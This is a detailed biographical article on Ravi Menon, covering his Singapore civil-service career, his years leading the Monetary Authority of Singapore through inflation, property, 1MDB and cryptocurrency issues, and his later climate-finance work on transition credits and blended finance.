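# Ravi Menon: civil servant, head of Singapore's central bank and climate ambassador

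## Education and early career, 1987–2011

Ravi Menon is a Singaporean economist and official. He led the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, from April 2011 to December 2023, longer than anyone before him, and became Singapore's first Ambassador for Climate Action in April 2024. He also chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), a non-profit that MAS set up in 2024 to promote financial technology internationally. According to the National University of Singapore's *Mr Ravi Menon*, he chairs ImpactSG, a philanthropic start-up, as well. In his first 24 years in public service, at MAS and then in two ministries, he worked on monetary policy, bank supervision, the Budget and trade.

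### The central bank and the civil service

The government founded MAS in 1971 to manage the official foreign reserves and oversee banking and finance, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Singapore's Reserves*. MAS conducts monetary policy by buying and selling foreign currency to steer the Singapore dollar's exchange rate, whereas most central banks move a short-term interest rate. It also regulates the whole financial sector, including banks, insurers and securities firms, and promotes Singapore as a financial centre.

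The managing director runs MAS day to day as its chief executive, under a board whose chairman is normally a senior minister. According to the May 2011 board list carried by Mondo Visione, a financial-markets news site, the chairman was Tharman Shanmugaratnam, also deputy prime minister and minister for finance, and the deputy chairman was the minister for trade and industry. Menon was a member. The managing director of MAS is therefore much closer to the cabinet than central bank governors in many other rich countries are.

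In a ministry, the minister is a politician and the permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant. Deputy secretaries rank below the permanent secretary, and each oversees part of the ministry's work. A ministry with a heavy workload may also have a second permanent secretary. Most permanent and deputy secretaries belong to the Administrative Service, the corps that staffs the top of the civil service.

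### Schooling and the first years at MAS

Menon went to Raffles Institution, one of Singapore's most selective schools. He was a prefect and scout leader and won the Prime Minister's Book Prize twice, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *9th S R Nathan Fellow*. He took an honours degree in economics at the National University of Singapore in 1987 and joined MAS the same year as a central banking officer. In 1993 he completed a Master of Public Administration at Harvard's Kennedy School on an MAS scholarship.

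The Public Service Commission (PSC) had reportedly turned Menon down for a government scholarship, long the usual route into the Administrative Service. When he became a permanent secretary in 2007, at the Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI), The Straits Times ran the headline "Rejected for PSC scholarship but he's now MTI perm sec". His route was uncommon. In *Changes in Appointment of Permanent Secretaries* (2009), the Public Service Division, the personnel arm of the civil service, gave short biographies of seven senior officials, including Menon. The other six had all held government, police or Colombo Plan scholarships and taken their first degrees abroad.

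He stayed at MAS for 16 years. The fullest account of his work there is the Public Service Division's *Another Permanent Secretary for the Ministry of Trade & Industry* (2007). He helped to formulate monetary policy and managed the bank's econometric model, a system of statistically estimated equations for forecasting the Singapore economy. He built up MAS's corporate communications and directed an exercise to define the institution's vision. He also worked on rules for banks and on liberalisation, the loosening of limits on competition in banking. He supervised the largest and most complex financial institutions "on a consolidated basis", meaning that one team examined a group's banking, insurance and securities businesses together so that the supervisor of one business would not miss risks in another. The Division describes his duties but does not attribute any specific policy of the period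 to him.

Menon also spent a year in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves the world's central banks. He worked there in the secretariat of the Financial Stability Forum, which the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 had established in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. The Forum could not compel countries to adopt sound standards of financial supervision, so it looked for incentives that would encourage them to do so. Menon helped to coordinate that work. He became an assistant managing director of MAS in 2002.

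### The Ministry of Finance and the reserves

In 2003 Menon moved on secondment to the Ministry of Finance as Deputy Secretary (Policy), and in 2005 he joined the Administrative Service. The Public Service Division wrote in 2007 that he had led a task force to review the investment policy of GIC, the state company that invests surplus foreign reserves for long-term return. He also started the *Budget Highlights*, a plainer guide to fiscal policy for the public, and led a working group that looked for the cheapest way to supply industry with water. He chaired a research network whose studies ranged from wage supplements to the adequacy of savings in the Central Provident Fund (CPF), Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. The Division said only that he "helped" with the conduct of fiscal policy, the annual Budget Statement and the 2004 package to encourage marriage and parenthood.

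According to GFTN's *Ravi Menon*, Menon helped formulate "a framework for spending the income from government reserves". The framework sets how much of the yearly return on the reserves the government may spend and how much it must leave for later generations.

The Ministry of Finance's *Net Investment Returns Contribution* describes two successive rules on how much of its investment returns the government may spend. From 2001, it could spend up to half of its actual net investment income, meaning dividends, interest and similar income, less the costs of investing. This excluded capital gains. Since 2008, it has been able to spend up to half of the *expected long-term real return* on the relevant assets, which includes capital gains and is adjusted for inflation. The relevant assets are those the state's investment bodies manage, minus what the government owes, so the returns needed to service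 its debt are excluded.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the investment bodies manage S$150 billion and the government owes S$50 billion, leaving relevant assets of S$100 billion. If the expected long-term return is 6% a year and expected inflation is 2%, the expected real return is about 4%, or S$4 billion, and the government may spend up to half of that, S$2 billion. In an average year the assets earn S$6 billion, so S$4 billion stays in the reserves even if the government spends the full S$2 billion. Half of what stays offsets inflation and the rest is real growth. Under the 2001 rule, if the same portfolio had paid S$3 billion in dividends and interest after costs, the ceiling would have been S$1.5 billion, however much the shares had gained in value.

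If markets fall and the relevant assets shrink to S$90 billion while the expected rate stays the same, the ceiling under the new rule falls only to S$1.8 billion. A rule based on each year's actual total return would have given the Budget nothing after a year of losses. The new rule also removed an incentive to favour dividend-paying shares, since under the old one a shift to faster-growing shares could reduce the money available to spend even as it raised the total return. But the new rule relies on a forecast, and if the expected rate is too high for many years, the government will spend more than half of what the reserves earn.

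Menon left the Ministry of Finance in the spring of 2007, before the change became law. Shanmugaratnam (2008) put it before Parliament that October in *Second Reading Speech for Constitution of Republic of Singapore (Amendment) Bill 2008*, and the new rule took effect on 1 April 2009. The Public Service Division credits Teo Ming Kian, permanent secretary at the ministry from 2006 to 2009, with an "instrumental role" in the framework. The Division's 2007 list of Menon's work at the ministry does not include it. Most likely, Menon worked on the design at a preparatory stage, and Teo and Shanmugaratnam carried it into law.

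The rule has since become a major part of Singapore's public finances. In the last year under the old rule, the Budget took in S$3.7 billion of investment income, Shanmugaratnam told Parliament in *Returns On Reserves And Government Spending*. The reserves now contribute about a fifth of the annual Budget, according to the Ministry of Finance. Part of the growth came from extending the rule to Temasek, the state holding company, which was at first left out. Shanmugaratnam (2015) proposed including it from the 2016 fiscal year in *Second Reading Speech by Mr Tharman Shanmugaratnam*.

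### Trade and Industry in the financial crisis

From April to June 2007 Menon was a fellow at the Civil Service College, where he oversaw the writing of a book on Singapore's policy innovations. On 1 July he became Second Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Trade and Industry, a new post that the government said was needed because of the ministry's growing workload. He received the Public Administration Medal (Gold) the same year. He became Permanent Secretary on 1 October 2009. Later biographies often merge the two posts as "Permanent Secretary, 2007–11", but during the worst of the financial crisis he was effectively deputy to the ministry's permanent secretary, Peter Ong, who from 2008 was also second permanent secretary at the Ministry of Finance.

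In April 2009, during a severe recession, the Ministry of Trade and Industry estimated that Singapore's economy had shrunk at an annualised rate of 19.7% in the first quarter. It forecast a contraction of 6 to 9% for the year, compared with the 2 to 5% it had forecast in January (*MTI Revises Forecasts for 2009 GDP Growth*, 2009).

By then the government had brought its Budget forward by a month and announced a S$20.5 billion Resilience Package. The Ministry of Finance's *Keeping Jobs, Building for the Future* (2009) divides it into S$5.1 billion for jobs, S$5.8 billion to stimulate bank lending, S$2.6 billion in tax relief and other help for businesses, S$2.6 billion for households, and S$4.4 billion for infrastructure, education and health facilities.

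The largest scheme was Jobs Credit, which Prime Minister Lee (2009) put at S$4.5 billion in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Singapore Tripartism Forum 2009*. For one year the state paid employers 12% of the first S$2,500 of each local worker's monthly wage, or up to S$300 a month per worker. The first quarterly payment sent S$920 million to 100,000 employers of some 1.3 million workers, according to the tax authority, IRAS (2009). Jobs Credit was a Ministry of Finance scheme. The ministry designed it with the Ministry of Manpower and paid it out with IRAS and the CPF Board, according to *The 2009 Budget and the Ministry of Finance’s Approach* (2009) in ETHOS, the Civil Service College's journal. Because they used wage records the state already held, firms did not have to apply.

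Menon's ministry had a larger part in the other main scheme, the Special Risk-Sharing Initiative. Singapore's banks were well capitalised but had grown afraid to lend, so the government took on 80% of the default risk on working-capital loans and 75% on trade finance. The scheme covered loans of up to S$5 million, whereas a forerunner in November 2008 had covered half the risk on loans of up to S$500,000. The Ministry of Finance developed the initiative with the Ministry of Trade and Industry and two of its agencies, SPRING Singapore for enterprise development and IE Singapore for trade promotion. ETHOS reports 729 approvals under government loan schemes in the first month, compared with 411 in January. The increase is evidence that the government acted quickly, but it does not show how many of those firms would have failed without the loans.

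The government paid for both schemes out of past reserves, which it may draw on only with the president's consent. The president agreed in principle to S$4.9 billion. The government drew S$4 billion and returned it in 2011, according to Valerie Chew's article for the National Library.

It is hard to establish how much of this was Menon's doing. On his retirement, the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2023) called him "instrumental" in seeing the economy through the crisis and said he worked with other agencies on measures to limit layoffs and strengthen industry. But this was a farewell tribute, and the same announcement credited Loh Khum Yean, then a deputy secretary at the same ministry, with a "key role". In 2009 the Division had called Teo instrumental in the Resilience Package. Menon certainly took part at a senior level, but there is no sign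 that either main scheme was his idea.

### Trade access and APEC

In 2009 Menon chaired the senior officials of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which Singapore hosted that year. APEC is a group of 21 economies that works through voluntary commitments. Early that year, Menon described a "strong consensus" that restrictions on trade and investment would deepen and prolong the downturn (APEC, 2009).

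Menon set out the argument at length in July in *Mr Ravi Menon at the APEC Study Centres Consortium Conference* (Menon, 2009). He warned of protectionism hidden in stimulus packages through "Buy Local" and "Lend Local" conditions, which are hard to detect. Singapore's own Jobs Credit applied only to citizens and permanent residents, but foreign-owned employers could claim it, and the German chipmaker Infineon publicly welcomed it. Menon also wanted APEC to look beyond tariffs, which had fallen in the region from an average of 17% in 1989 to 5.5% in 2004. He argued that the remaining obstacles lay in domestic regulation ("behind the border") and in transport and supply chains ("across the border").

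Menon saw APEC's lack of binding rules as a strength, arguing that members without legal obligations would set themselves higher goals and that peer pressure would keep them moving. His own example weakens this argument, since he conceded that there had been "some slippage" on the pledge APEC's leaders made in Lima in 2008 to raise no new trade barriers for twelve months. Near the end he turned to growth that would be more widely shared and take account of climate change. He approached climate as a trade official would, asking for better energy efficiency and for climate measures that did not inhibit trade.

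The Public Service Division also credits him with developing the architecture of the Comprehensive and Progressive Trans-Pacific Partnership and with progress on a free trade agreement with the European Union. During his time at the ministry, the Pacific talks were still about its predecessor, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which included the United States. Both agreements were completed under Loh, who became the ministry's permanent secretary in 2016.

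Menon left the ministry on 2 April 2011 to lead MAS. The International Adviser's *Singapore regulator appoints new managing director* (2011) wrongly described him as the bank's deputy managing director at the time. He had not worked at MAS since 2003 and had never held that rank. The Public Service Division's *New Managing Director at MAS* (2011) states that he gave up the post of Permanent Secretary (Trade and Industry) on the day he took over.

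## Managing director of the Monetary Authority, 2011–2023

Menon took over the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) on 2 April 2011 from Heng Swee Keat, who had led it since June 2005. Heng retired from the Administrative Service that day but stayed on the MAS board, according to MAS's *New Managing Director For MAS And Changes To The MAS Board* (2011). Menon served under three chairmen: Goh Chok Tong, a former prime minister, for the first month, then Shanmugaratnam until July 2023, and then Lawrence Wong, who was also finance minister.

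### Steering inflation through the exchange rate

MAS has centred its monetary policy on the exchange rate since 1981. Ong Chong Tee, one of Menon's deputies, explains why in *An exchange-rate-centred monetary policy system*. Singapore imports nearly all its food and energy, and almost 40 cents of every dollar spent there goes on imports. Interest rates have much less effect than the exchange rate because the multinational companies that dominate the corporate sector borrow through their head offices abroad, and money moves freely between Singapore's large offshore banking centre and its domestic banks. If MAS tried to raise domestic interest rates, funds would flow in from abroad and push them down again.

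MAS measures the Singapore dollar against a basket of its main trading partners' currencies. It sets a band for the resulting index, the Singapore dollar nominal effective exchange rate (S$NEER), and mostly lets the market move the currency inside that band. MAS can buy Singapore dollars with its foreign reserves if the index nears the bottom of the band, and sell Singapore dollars if it nears the top. These trades also change the amount of money in the banking system, so MAS offsets the unwanted part by borrowing from banks or lending to them.

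MAS changes policy by adjusting the band's slope, centre or width. If the centre is at 100, a slope of 2% a year raises it to 102 over twelve months, whereas a re-centring could move it there overnight. A wider band lets the currency fluctuate more without favouring a rise or a fall. MAS does not publish the exact slope or level, but bank analysts estimate them with their own models.

A stronger currency makes imports cheaper. If a crate of food costs US$100 and a US dollar costs S$1.40, the importer pays S$140. If the US dollar then falls to S$1.33, the same crate costs S$133, or 5% less. If the world price meanwhile rises to US$110, the importer pays S$146.30, an increase of 4.5% instead of 10%. Shoppers get only as much of the difference as importers and retailers pass on.

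The second effect is slower. A stronger currency reduces foreign demand for Singapore's exports, so firms need fewer workers and wages rise more slowly. The policy can therefore reduce growth and employment, just as higher interest rates can. MAS also gives up control of domestic interest rates, which largely follow foreign rates and investors' expectations about the Singapore dollar.

Weak inflation was the problem for much of Menon's first decade. MAS reduced the slope of its exchange-rate band in steps from January 2015 and reached zero in April 2016, during 24 consecutive months in which consumer prices were lower than a year earlier. It tightened policy again in 2018, then returned the slope to zero and lowered the band when the pandemic struck in 2020.

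In October 2021 MAS raised the slope slightly from zero, its first tightening in three years (Free Malaysia Today, *Singapore unexpectedly tightens monetary policy as costs mount*, 2021). Core inflation, which excludes private transport and accommodation, was then only about 1%, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2021) expected it to reach 1–2% the next year as demand recovered and supplies stayed tight.

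MAS tightened policy three more times by July 2022, twice outside its usual April and October reviews. It raised the slope of the band in January, raised it again and re-centred the band upwards in April, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and re-centred it upwards again in July. Menon (2022), in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2021/2022*, said the currency had gained nearly 4% since early October 2021. He estimated that the four moves would lower core inflation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in each of 2022 and 2023.

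That figure is MAS's own estimate of what would have happened without the tightening. Menon also pointed out that headline inflation had averaged 5.0% so far that year, compared with 8.2% in the United States and 6.8% in the eurozone. This is weaker evidence, because those economies differed from Singapore in many ways besides exchange-rate policy. The currency could absorb only part of the shock, because import prices in May 2022 were 27% higher than a year before. Menon argued against trying to offset all of it, because an appreciation that large would have sharply cut growth and raised unemployment. He looked to government cash grants and utility rebates to protect poorer households, and to returning foreign workers to ease the labour shortage.

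The appreciation also affected MAS's accounts, because MAS holds its reserves in foreign currencies but reports in Singapore dollars. Currency translation cost it S$8.7 billion in the 2021/22 financial year, and it made an overall loss of S$7.4 billion.

MAS tightened policy for a fifth time in October 2022 and held it steady in April 2023. By September 2023 core inflation had fallen to 3%, and Menon called policy "appropriately tight", the South China Morning Post reported. Inflation was still about twice its average since 2000.

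### Limits on borrowing for property

MAS does not set interest rates, so the very low rates abroad after the 2008 financial crisis also lowered mortgage rates in Singapore. Private home prices rose by about 60% between 2009 and 2013, twice as fast as nominal incomes. The government responded with stamp duties, set by the Ministry of Finance, and lending limits, set by MAS. It introduced these measures in seven rounds, starting before Menon arrived and ending in January 2013. In the last round, MAS cut the maximum loan from 60% to 50% of the property's value for buyers with one outstanding housing loan, and from 60% to 40% for those with two or more.

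MAS introduced the most lasting measure, the Total Debt Servicing Ratio, on 29 June 2013. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2013) told lenders that a borrower's monthly repayments on all debts, including the new property loan, should not exceed 60% of gross monthly income. Lenders could count no more than 70% of bonuses, commissions and rent as income. They also had to calculate repayments on a new housing loan at 3.5% interest, or at the market rate if that was higher.

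A borrower might earn a monthly salary of S$8,000 plus commissions averaging S$2,000, and pay S$1,000 a month on a car loan. The bank counts S$9,400 of income, so total repayments may reach S$5,640, leaving up to S$4,640 for the mortgage. If the bank charges 1.5% interest, it must still test the loan at 3.5%, which gives the household some protection when rates rise.

By early 2017 private home prices had fallen by nearly 12% from their peak, and annual growth in housing loans had slowed from about 20% in 2010 to 4%. The stamp duties and lending limits were in force at the same time, so their separate effects cannot be determined from these figures. Menon (2017), in *MAS' Annual Report 2016/17*, resisted calls to relax the measures. He argued that mortgage rates were still very low and that investors shut out of other Asian cities might turn to Singapore. He said MAS could adjust the loan-to-value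 limits with the market, but he meant the debt servicing ratio to be permanent. The government made small concessions in March 2017, including an exemption for some owners borrowing against their homes, often to pay for retirement.

MAS later lowered the cap on the ratio to 55%. When interest rates rose in 2022, Menon reported that the median new borrower's ratio was 43% and that fewer than 1% of mortgages were non-performing. That September, MAS raised the minimum test rate by half a percentage point, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS, MND and HDB announce measures to ensure prudent borrowing*.

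### The 1MDB case

1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) was a Malaysian state fund at the centre of a money-laundering scheme that ran through shell companies in several countries. Some of the money passed through banks in Singapore. finews.asia's *Regulator Reflects on 1MDB Trauma* said the scandal was probably the biggest test of Menon's career.

On 24 May 2016 MAS announced that it would close the Singapore arm of BSI, a Swiss private bank. MAS had last withdrawn a merchant bank's approval in 1984. Inspectors had found that BSI processed transactions with little economic substance and accepted clients' explanations over the objections of its own compliance officers. Some employees had misled auditors. MAS fined the bank S$13.3 million for 41 breaches and referred six current and former managers and staff to the public prosecutor, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *MAS Directs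 BSI Bank To Shut Down In Singapore* (2016). Menon called BSI the worst case of control lapses and gross misconduct MAS had seen in Singapore's financial sector.

Falcon, another Swiss private bank, lost its approval that October, days after police arrested its branch manager. *Singapore Gets Serious About Money Laundering* (2016), by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that MAS doubted Falcon could ever comply with the rules.

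MAS finished its two-year review in May 2017. It had fined eight banks, including Singapore's DBS and UOB, a total of S$29.1 million. BSI's fine made up nearly half of that. Credit Suisse paid S$0.7 million and UOB S$0.9 million, so the publicity probably hurt the larger banks more than the fines did. MAS's *Financial Penalties Imposed On Credit Suisse And UOB For 1MDB-Related Transactions* (2017) also lists lifetime industry bans for two former bankers.

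MAS had inspected BSI in 2011 and found weaknesses, which the bank corrected. In 2014 MAS found serious shortcomings in BSI's checks on the assets behind customers' investment funds and told the management to improve its controls. Only a third, more intrusive inspection in 2015 led to the closure. Asked why nobody had caught the flows sooner, Menon replied that regulators around the world had not recognised them as illicit at the time and that clues began to emerge only in 2014, according to an AFP report in Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror. His answer is reasonable for the 1MDB money but weaker for BSI, because MAS already knew that the bank's controls were poor.

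Menon (2016), in *MAS' Annual Report 2015/16*, accepted that the affair had dented Singapore's reputation, and he refused to take comfort from similar failures in other financial centres. He thought the rules were adequate and blamed poor compliance. MAS had already increased its on-site money-laundering inspections from 108 in the three years to early 2013 to 608 in the next three. It now set up one department for money-laundering supervision and another for enforcement, and Menon promised to name the worst offenders publicly.

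### Fintech and the digital banks

In 2015 MAS formed a financial technology group under a chief fintech officer and committed S$225 million to the sector over five years. At the first Singapore FinTech Festival, Menon (2016) said in *Singapore's FinTech journey* that regulation "must not front-run innovation". He meant that MAS should watch a new technology closely but write rules only once the risk became material, and then in proportion to it.

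The regulatory sandbox put this into practice. MAS proposed it on 6 June 2016 and issued final guidelines on 16 November, according to the legal news publisher Conventus Law (2016). A firm with a new product first agrees with MAS on the limits of a trial. MAS then decides which rules to relax within those limits and for how long. Real customers use the product, but the damage stays small if it fails. MetLife's innovation unit, for example, used the sandbox to test insurance against gestational diabetes that paid out automatically.

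The festival grew from more than 11,000 participants in 2016 to more than 25,000 in 2017 (Menon, *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*, 2017) and close to 40,000 in 2018. In his 2018 festival speech, *Singapore FinTech*, Menon said that MAS and a group of banks had shelved a shared system for checking the identity of corporate customers because it would have cost the banks more than it saved them. In the same speech, he released the FEAT principles on the use of AI in finance.

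MAS both regulates and promotes the industry, and some observers distrusted the combination. Satyajit Das, a former banker and author, warned in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Why Fintech Startups Love Singapore's Hawk-Eyed Central Banker* that fintech firms gravitate to places with light regulation and that the resulting weaknesses may appear only in a crisis. Menon conceded an "inherent tension" between the two roles and said a regulator interested only in innovation would create "a cowboy town".

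MAS could be cautious, as it was in issuing digital bank licences. In June 2019 it offered up to five to firms from outside banking. Digital full banks could take deposits from the public, while digital wholesale banks would serve smaller businesses and other non-retail customers, according to Sovereign Group's *MAS announces first licences to operate new Digital Banks in Singapore*. In December 2020 MAS chose four of the fourteen qualifying applicants and left one wholesale licence unused (Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2020). The full licences went to a consortium of the ride-hailing company Grab and the telecoms group Singtel, and to the internet company Sea. The wholesale licences went to a subsidiary of Ant Group and to a consortium led by China's Greenland Financial. Menon expected the newcomers to "thrive alongside the incumbent banks" and improve services for neglected customers,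 according to Euromoney's *Singapore's four new digital bank licences embrace Chinese and home-grown potential*.

### Digital assets without speculation

By 2022 MAS was trying to attract blockchain companies while removing cryptocurrency advertisements from train stations. Critics accused it of reversing its policy, and applicants complained of slow licensing. Menon (2022) answered them on 29 August in *Yes to digital asset innovation, no to cryptocurrency speculation*, explaining at length what MAS wanted.

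His case depended on the difference between digital assets and cryptocurrencies. A digital asset is anything of value whose ownership a digital token represents, such as a bond, a bank deposit or a carbon credit. A distributed ledger is a shared record of who owns these tokens, and a blockchain is one type. Together, digital assets and distributed ledgers could let banks settle trades in minutes instead of days and divide expensive assets into small shares. A cryptocurrency is the token that a ledger issues for its own use, such as rewarding the participants who verify transactions. Menon accepted that it was useful within the network, but argued that people traded it elsewhere at prices unrelated to any economic value, which made it useless as money and dangerous for ordinary investors.

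MAS supported stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the US dollar, as long as they were backed by sound reserves. It also saw promise in a central bank digital currency for payments between financial institutions, especially across borders, but little need for one for the public, who could already make fast, free electronic payments.

Menon proposed obstacles to retail cryptocurrency trading, such as suitability tests and limits on trading with borrowed money. He rejected a ban because anyone with a phone could reach an overseas exchange. He said that many licence applicants did not know how to manage the risk of illicit finance and that MAS would not lower its standards to speed up licensing.

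The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Singapore should be a hub for digital assets but not cryptocurrency* (2022) asked whether digital assets and cryptocurrencies could be separated. They can be where banks run the ledger themselves, as in most of Menon's examples, because such a network does not need a publicly traded coin to reward strangers for maintaining it. Separation is much harder on an open blockchain, because users pay for transactions in the cryptocurrency that MAS wanted the public to avoid.

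### The failures of 2022

Several of the largest cryptocurrency failures of 2022 had links to Singapore. In May the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, and its sister token Luna, once worth more than US$100, fell to almost nothing. Three Arrows Capital, a cryptocurrency hedge fund, became insolvent soon afterwards. Press reports called the companies "Singapore-based", which raised questions about what MAS had been supervising.

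Menon replied in July that Terraform Labs, Three Arrows and Vauld had little to do with Singapore's cryptocurrency regulation. Terraform, the company behind TerraUSD, had never held or sought a licence. Three Arrows had managed funds in Singapore under a lighter registration regime but had stopped before the trouble that led to its insolvency. Vauld, a lending platform also in difficulty, had applied for a licence and was still waiting. The defence is strongest for Terraform, since Three Arrows had been registered with MAS as a fund manager, even if the rules for payment firms did not apply to it.

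After the exchange FTX failed in November 2022, critics said the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) had not protected local customers. MAS (2022) answered that it could not have ring-fenced their money or made FTX hold reserves, because FTX operated offshore without a Singapore licence. Critics also objected that MAS had put FTX's larger rival Binance on its Investor Alert List in September 2021 but, as Blockworks reported, never listed FTX. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS replied that Binance had actively sought Singapore customers, with prices in Singapore dollars and local payment methods, and that MAS had no evidence of FTX doing the same. But Singapore had been among the countries with the most FTX users, according to figures from the data company CoinGecko reported by Forkast, so the alert list was a poor guide to which exchanges were safe.

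These replies concerned jurisdiction and were largely right about it. But Menon had acknowledged in July that cryptocurrency rules in Singapore, as in most countries, dealt mainly with money laundering and did not yet cover consumer protection or the reserves behind stablecoins. MAS promised consultations on both by October. A licence would have given customers less protection than many probably assumed. At that year's festival, a week before FTX failed, Menon (2022), in *FinTech in its element*, called the downturn "an overdue cleansing" of unsustainable businesses.

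### International posts, honours and retirement

While at MAS, Menon chaired the Financial Stability Board's Standing Committee on Standards Implementation and the deputies of the International Monetary and Financial Committee, according to Central Banking's *MAS' Ravi Menon on Fed policy, China and global regulation*. The Board succeeded the Forum whose secretariat he had joined in Basel, and the standing committee monitored whether countries adopted the Board's standards. The deputies prepare discussions for the finance ministers and central bank governors on the other committee, which advises the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Menon also chaired the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors concerned with climate risk.

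The government awarded Menon the Meritorious Service Medal in 2017, and *The Banker* magazine named him central bank governor of the year for Asia-Pacific in 2018. *Central Banking* named MAS central bank of the year in 2019.

In early 2023 the press reported that Menon would leave when his term ended on 31 May, but on 12 May MAS announced his reappointment until 31 May 2025, according to Central Banking's *Ravi Menon reappointed as MAS chief for two more years* (2023). On 4 September MAS announced that he would retire from public service on 31 December 2023, 17 months before his new term was due to end.

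His successor was Chia Der Jiun, permanent secretary at the Ministry of Manpower, who had spent 18 years at MAS and had run monetary policy operations and reserve management there, according to The Star's *Singapore appoints Chia Der Jiun as central bank head from Jan 1* (2023). Central Banking's *Menon to step down as MAS head* (2023) reported that Chia's term would start on 1 January 2024 and last two and a half years.

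## Climate finance and the ambassadorship, 2019–2026

Climate change became part of Menon's work at MAS because it can cause losses at the banks and insurers MAS supervises. A flood can wreck the factory that secures a loan. A carbon tax or cheaper technology can make a coal plant unprofitable before its owner has repaid the bank. Supervisors use the term "physical risk" for losses from floods, storms and heat, and "transition risk" for losses from the shift to a low-carbon economy. If many lenders hold similar loans, they may all lose money at once, so central banks treat climate change as a threat to financial stability.

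MAS launched its Green Finance Action Plan in November 2019. It combined regulation with promotion, as it had in fintech. It set aside US$2 billion to invest with asset managers that would expand green investment work in Singapore. In December 2020 it issued guidelines on how banks, insurers and asset managers should manage environmental risk. It also built Project Greenprint to improve companies' environmental data. The project has since become an independent platform that helps smaller firms with their reporting, according to Eco-Business' *Former central bank chief appointed Singapore's inaugural climate action ambassador*.

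MAS was a founding member of the Network for Greening the Financial System, which develops climate scenarios and advice for financial supervisors. Menon chaired the network from 2022 until he retired from MAS, by which time it had more than 120 members. Like the Financial Stability Forum and APEC, which he was involved with earlier in his career, the network could advise its members but not compel them.

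Such guidelines protect banks from climate losses, but they do not pay for new power stations. A bank can reduce its risk by refusing to lend to high-emission businesses, which then have less money to cut their emissions. Menon's later work at MAS focused more on transition finance, which helps fund those cuts. The National Climate Change Secretariat's *Appointment of Singapore's Ambassador for Climate Action* credits him with leading MAS's efforts on a taxonomy, a blended finance platform and transition credits.

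### The taxonomy and blended finance

Banks can easily classify a loan to a wind farm as green, but it is harder to classify a loan to a cement works that will cut its emissions by a third and still pollute heavily. The Singapore-Asia Taxonomy, which MAS published in December 2023, sets technical thresholds for both green and transition activities in eight sectors. Menon (2024), in *Three Priorities and Three Enablers for Asia's Climate Transition*, said these sectors produce 90% of Asia's emissions. The taxonomy also sets criteria for closing a coal plant early, which cover both the plant and the company that owns it.

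Investors can use a taxonomy to identify which projects deserve the label, but it doesn't make those projects profitable. Blended finance is meant to do that. In a hypothetical example, a US$100 million power project earns US$7 million a year, or 7%, but commercial investors want 9%. If governments and charities provide US$30 million and accept a 2% return, they receive US$0.6 million a year. The remaining US$6.4 million gives the commercial investors just over 9% on their US$70 million. These funders can also agree to bear the first losses. Either way, they subsidise private investors, and they waste the subsidy if those investors would have invested anyway.

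Singapore's platform, Financing Asia's Transition Partnership (FAST-P), aims to raise US$5 billion. It plans separate funds for energy transition, green investments such as electric vehicles and waste management, and heavy industry. Menon listed the Asian Development Bank, the International Finance Corporation and Temasek among its contributors. *Singapore working with banks on blended finance vehicle for climate adaptation* (Lim, 2026) reported that FAST-P was still raising the money in July 2026. Menon said that month that the government was exploring a similar vehicle for South-east Asian adaptation projects, which protect people against the effects of climate change. These are harder to finance because many, such as sea walls, have no paying customers.

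By Menon's figures, Asia needs at least US$1.1 trillion a year for climate projects and falls short by at least US$815 billion. Even if FAST-P raised its full US$5 billion, it would cover less than 1% of one year's shortfall, so it matters mainly if other investors copy it.

### Paying to close a coal plant

Coal plants in Asia are on average less than 15 years old, and many have long contracts that guarantee them a buyer. Closing one early means compensating its owner and finding another source of electricity. In a 2023 working paper, MAS proposed to raise some of the money through transition credits. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide avoided by closing a coal plant early and replacing it with cleaner energy.

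A hypothetical coal plant generates 1.5 million megawatt-hours a year, emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and has a contract until 2040. If it closes in 2030, the owner loses US$30 million a year in profit, and clean replacement power costs US$30 million a year more than the coal power. Over ten years, these amounts total US$600 million, excluding interest and support for workers. If solar panels and batteries replace all the output, the closure avoids 15 million tonnes of emissions, and the credits must sell for US$40 each to cover the total.

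If new solar replaces only 40% of the output, other plants on the grid must supply the rest. If those plants emit half a tonne per megawatt-hour, their extra emissions, called leakage in carbon markets, come to 4.5 million tonnes over the decade. That leaves 10.5 million credits, each of which must sell for about US$57 if the total cost is unchanged.

The result also depends on what the owner would have done without the credits. If the plant would have closed in 2035 anyway, half of the 15 million credits in the first case represent no reduction and cannot offset a buyer's emissions.

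### The Philippine pilots

At COP28, the UN climate conference of December 2023, MAS formed a coalition called TRACTION to develop the credits. The Philippine energy company ACEN announced at the same conference that it would explore using them for the South Luzon coal plant, which it manages. The plant opened in 2015. A refinancing in 2022 had already brought its retirement forward to 2040, and the credits would bring it forward to 2030.

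Eco-Business' *Verra launches world's first transition credits methodology* gives an earlier estimate that the closure could avoid about 19 million tonnes. In May 2026 ACEN's chief executive, Eric Francia, put the price at about US$35–50 a tonne, according to S&P Global's *IEA urges balanced transition credits for early Southeast Asia coal exits* (2026). These figures imply revenue of US$665–950 million before any deduction for leakage. The replacement, a 1,400-megawatt solar farm with batteries, would cost about US$1.5 billion, according to *ACEN plans to replace SLTEC with $1.5B solar farm* (2024). Credits could therefore cover much of this cost, but ACEN would still depend on selling the electricity.

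Work on the rules and agreements has advanced further than the project itself. Verra (2025), which runs a large carbon-crediting programme, published the first method for counting the avoided emissions in May 2025. TRACTION's final report, published that November, estimated that about a third of coal plants in 15 Asian markets could generate credits, according to Fintech News Singapore. On 30 April 2026, Singapore and the Philippines signed an agreement that lets them transfer credits under the Paris Agreement.

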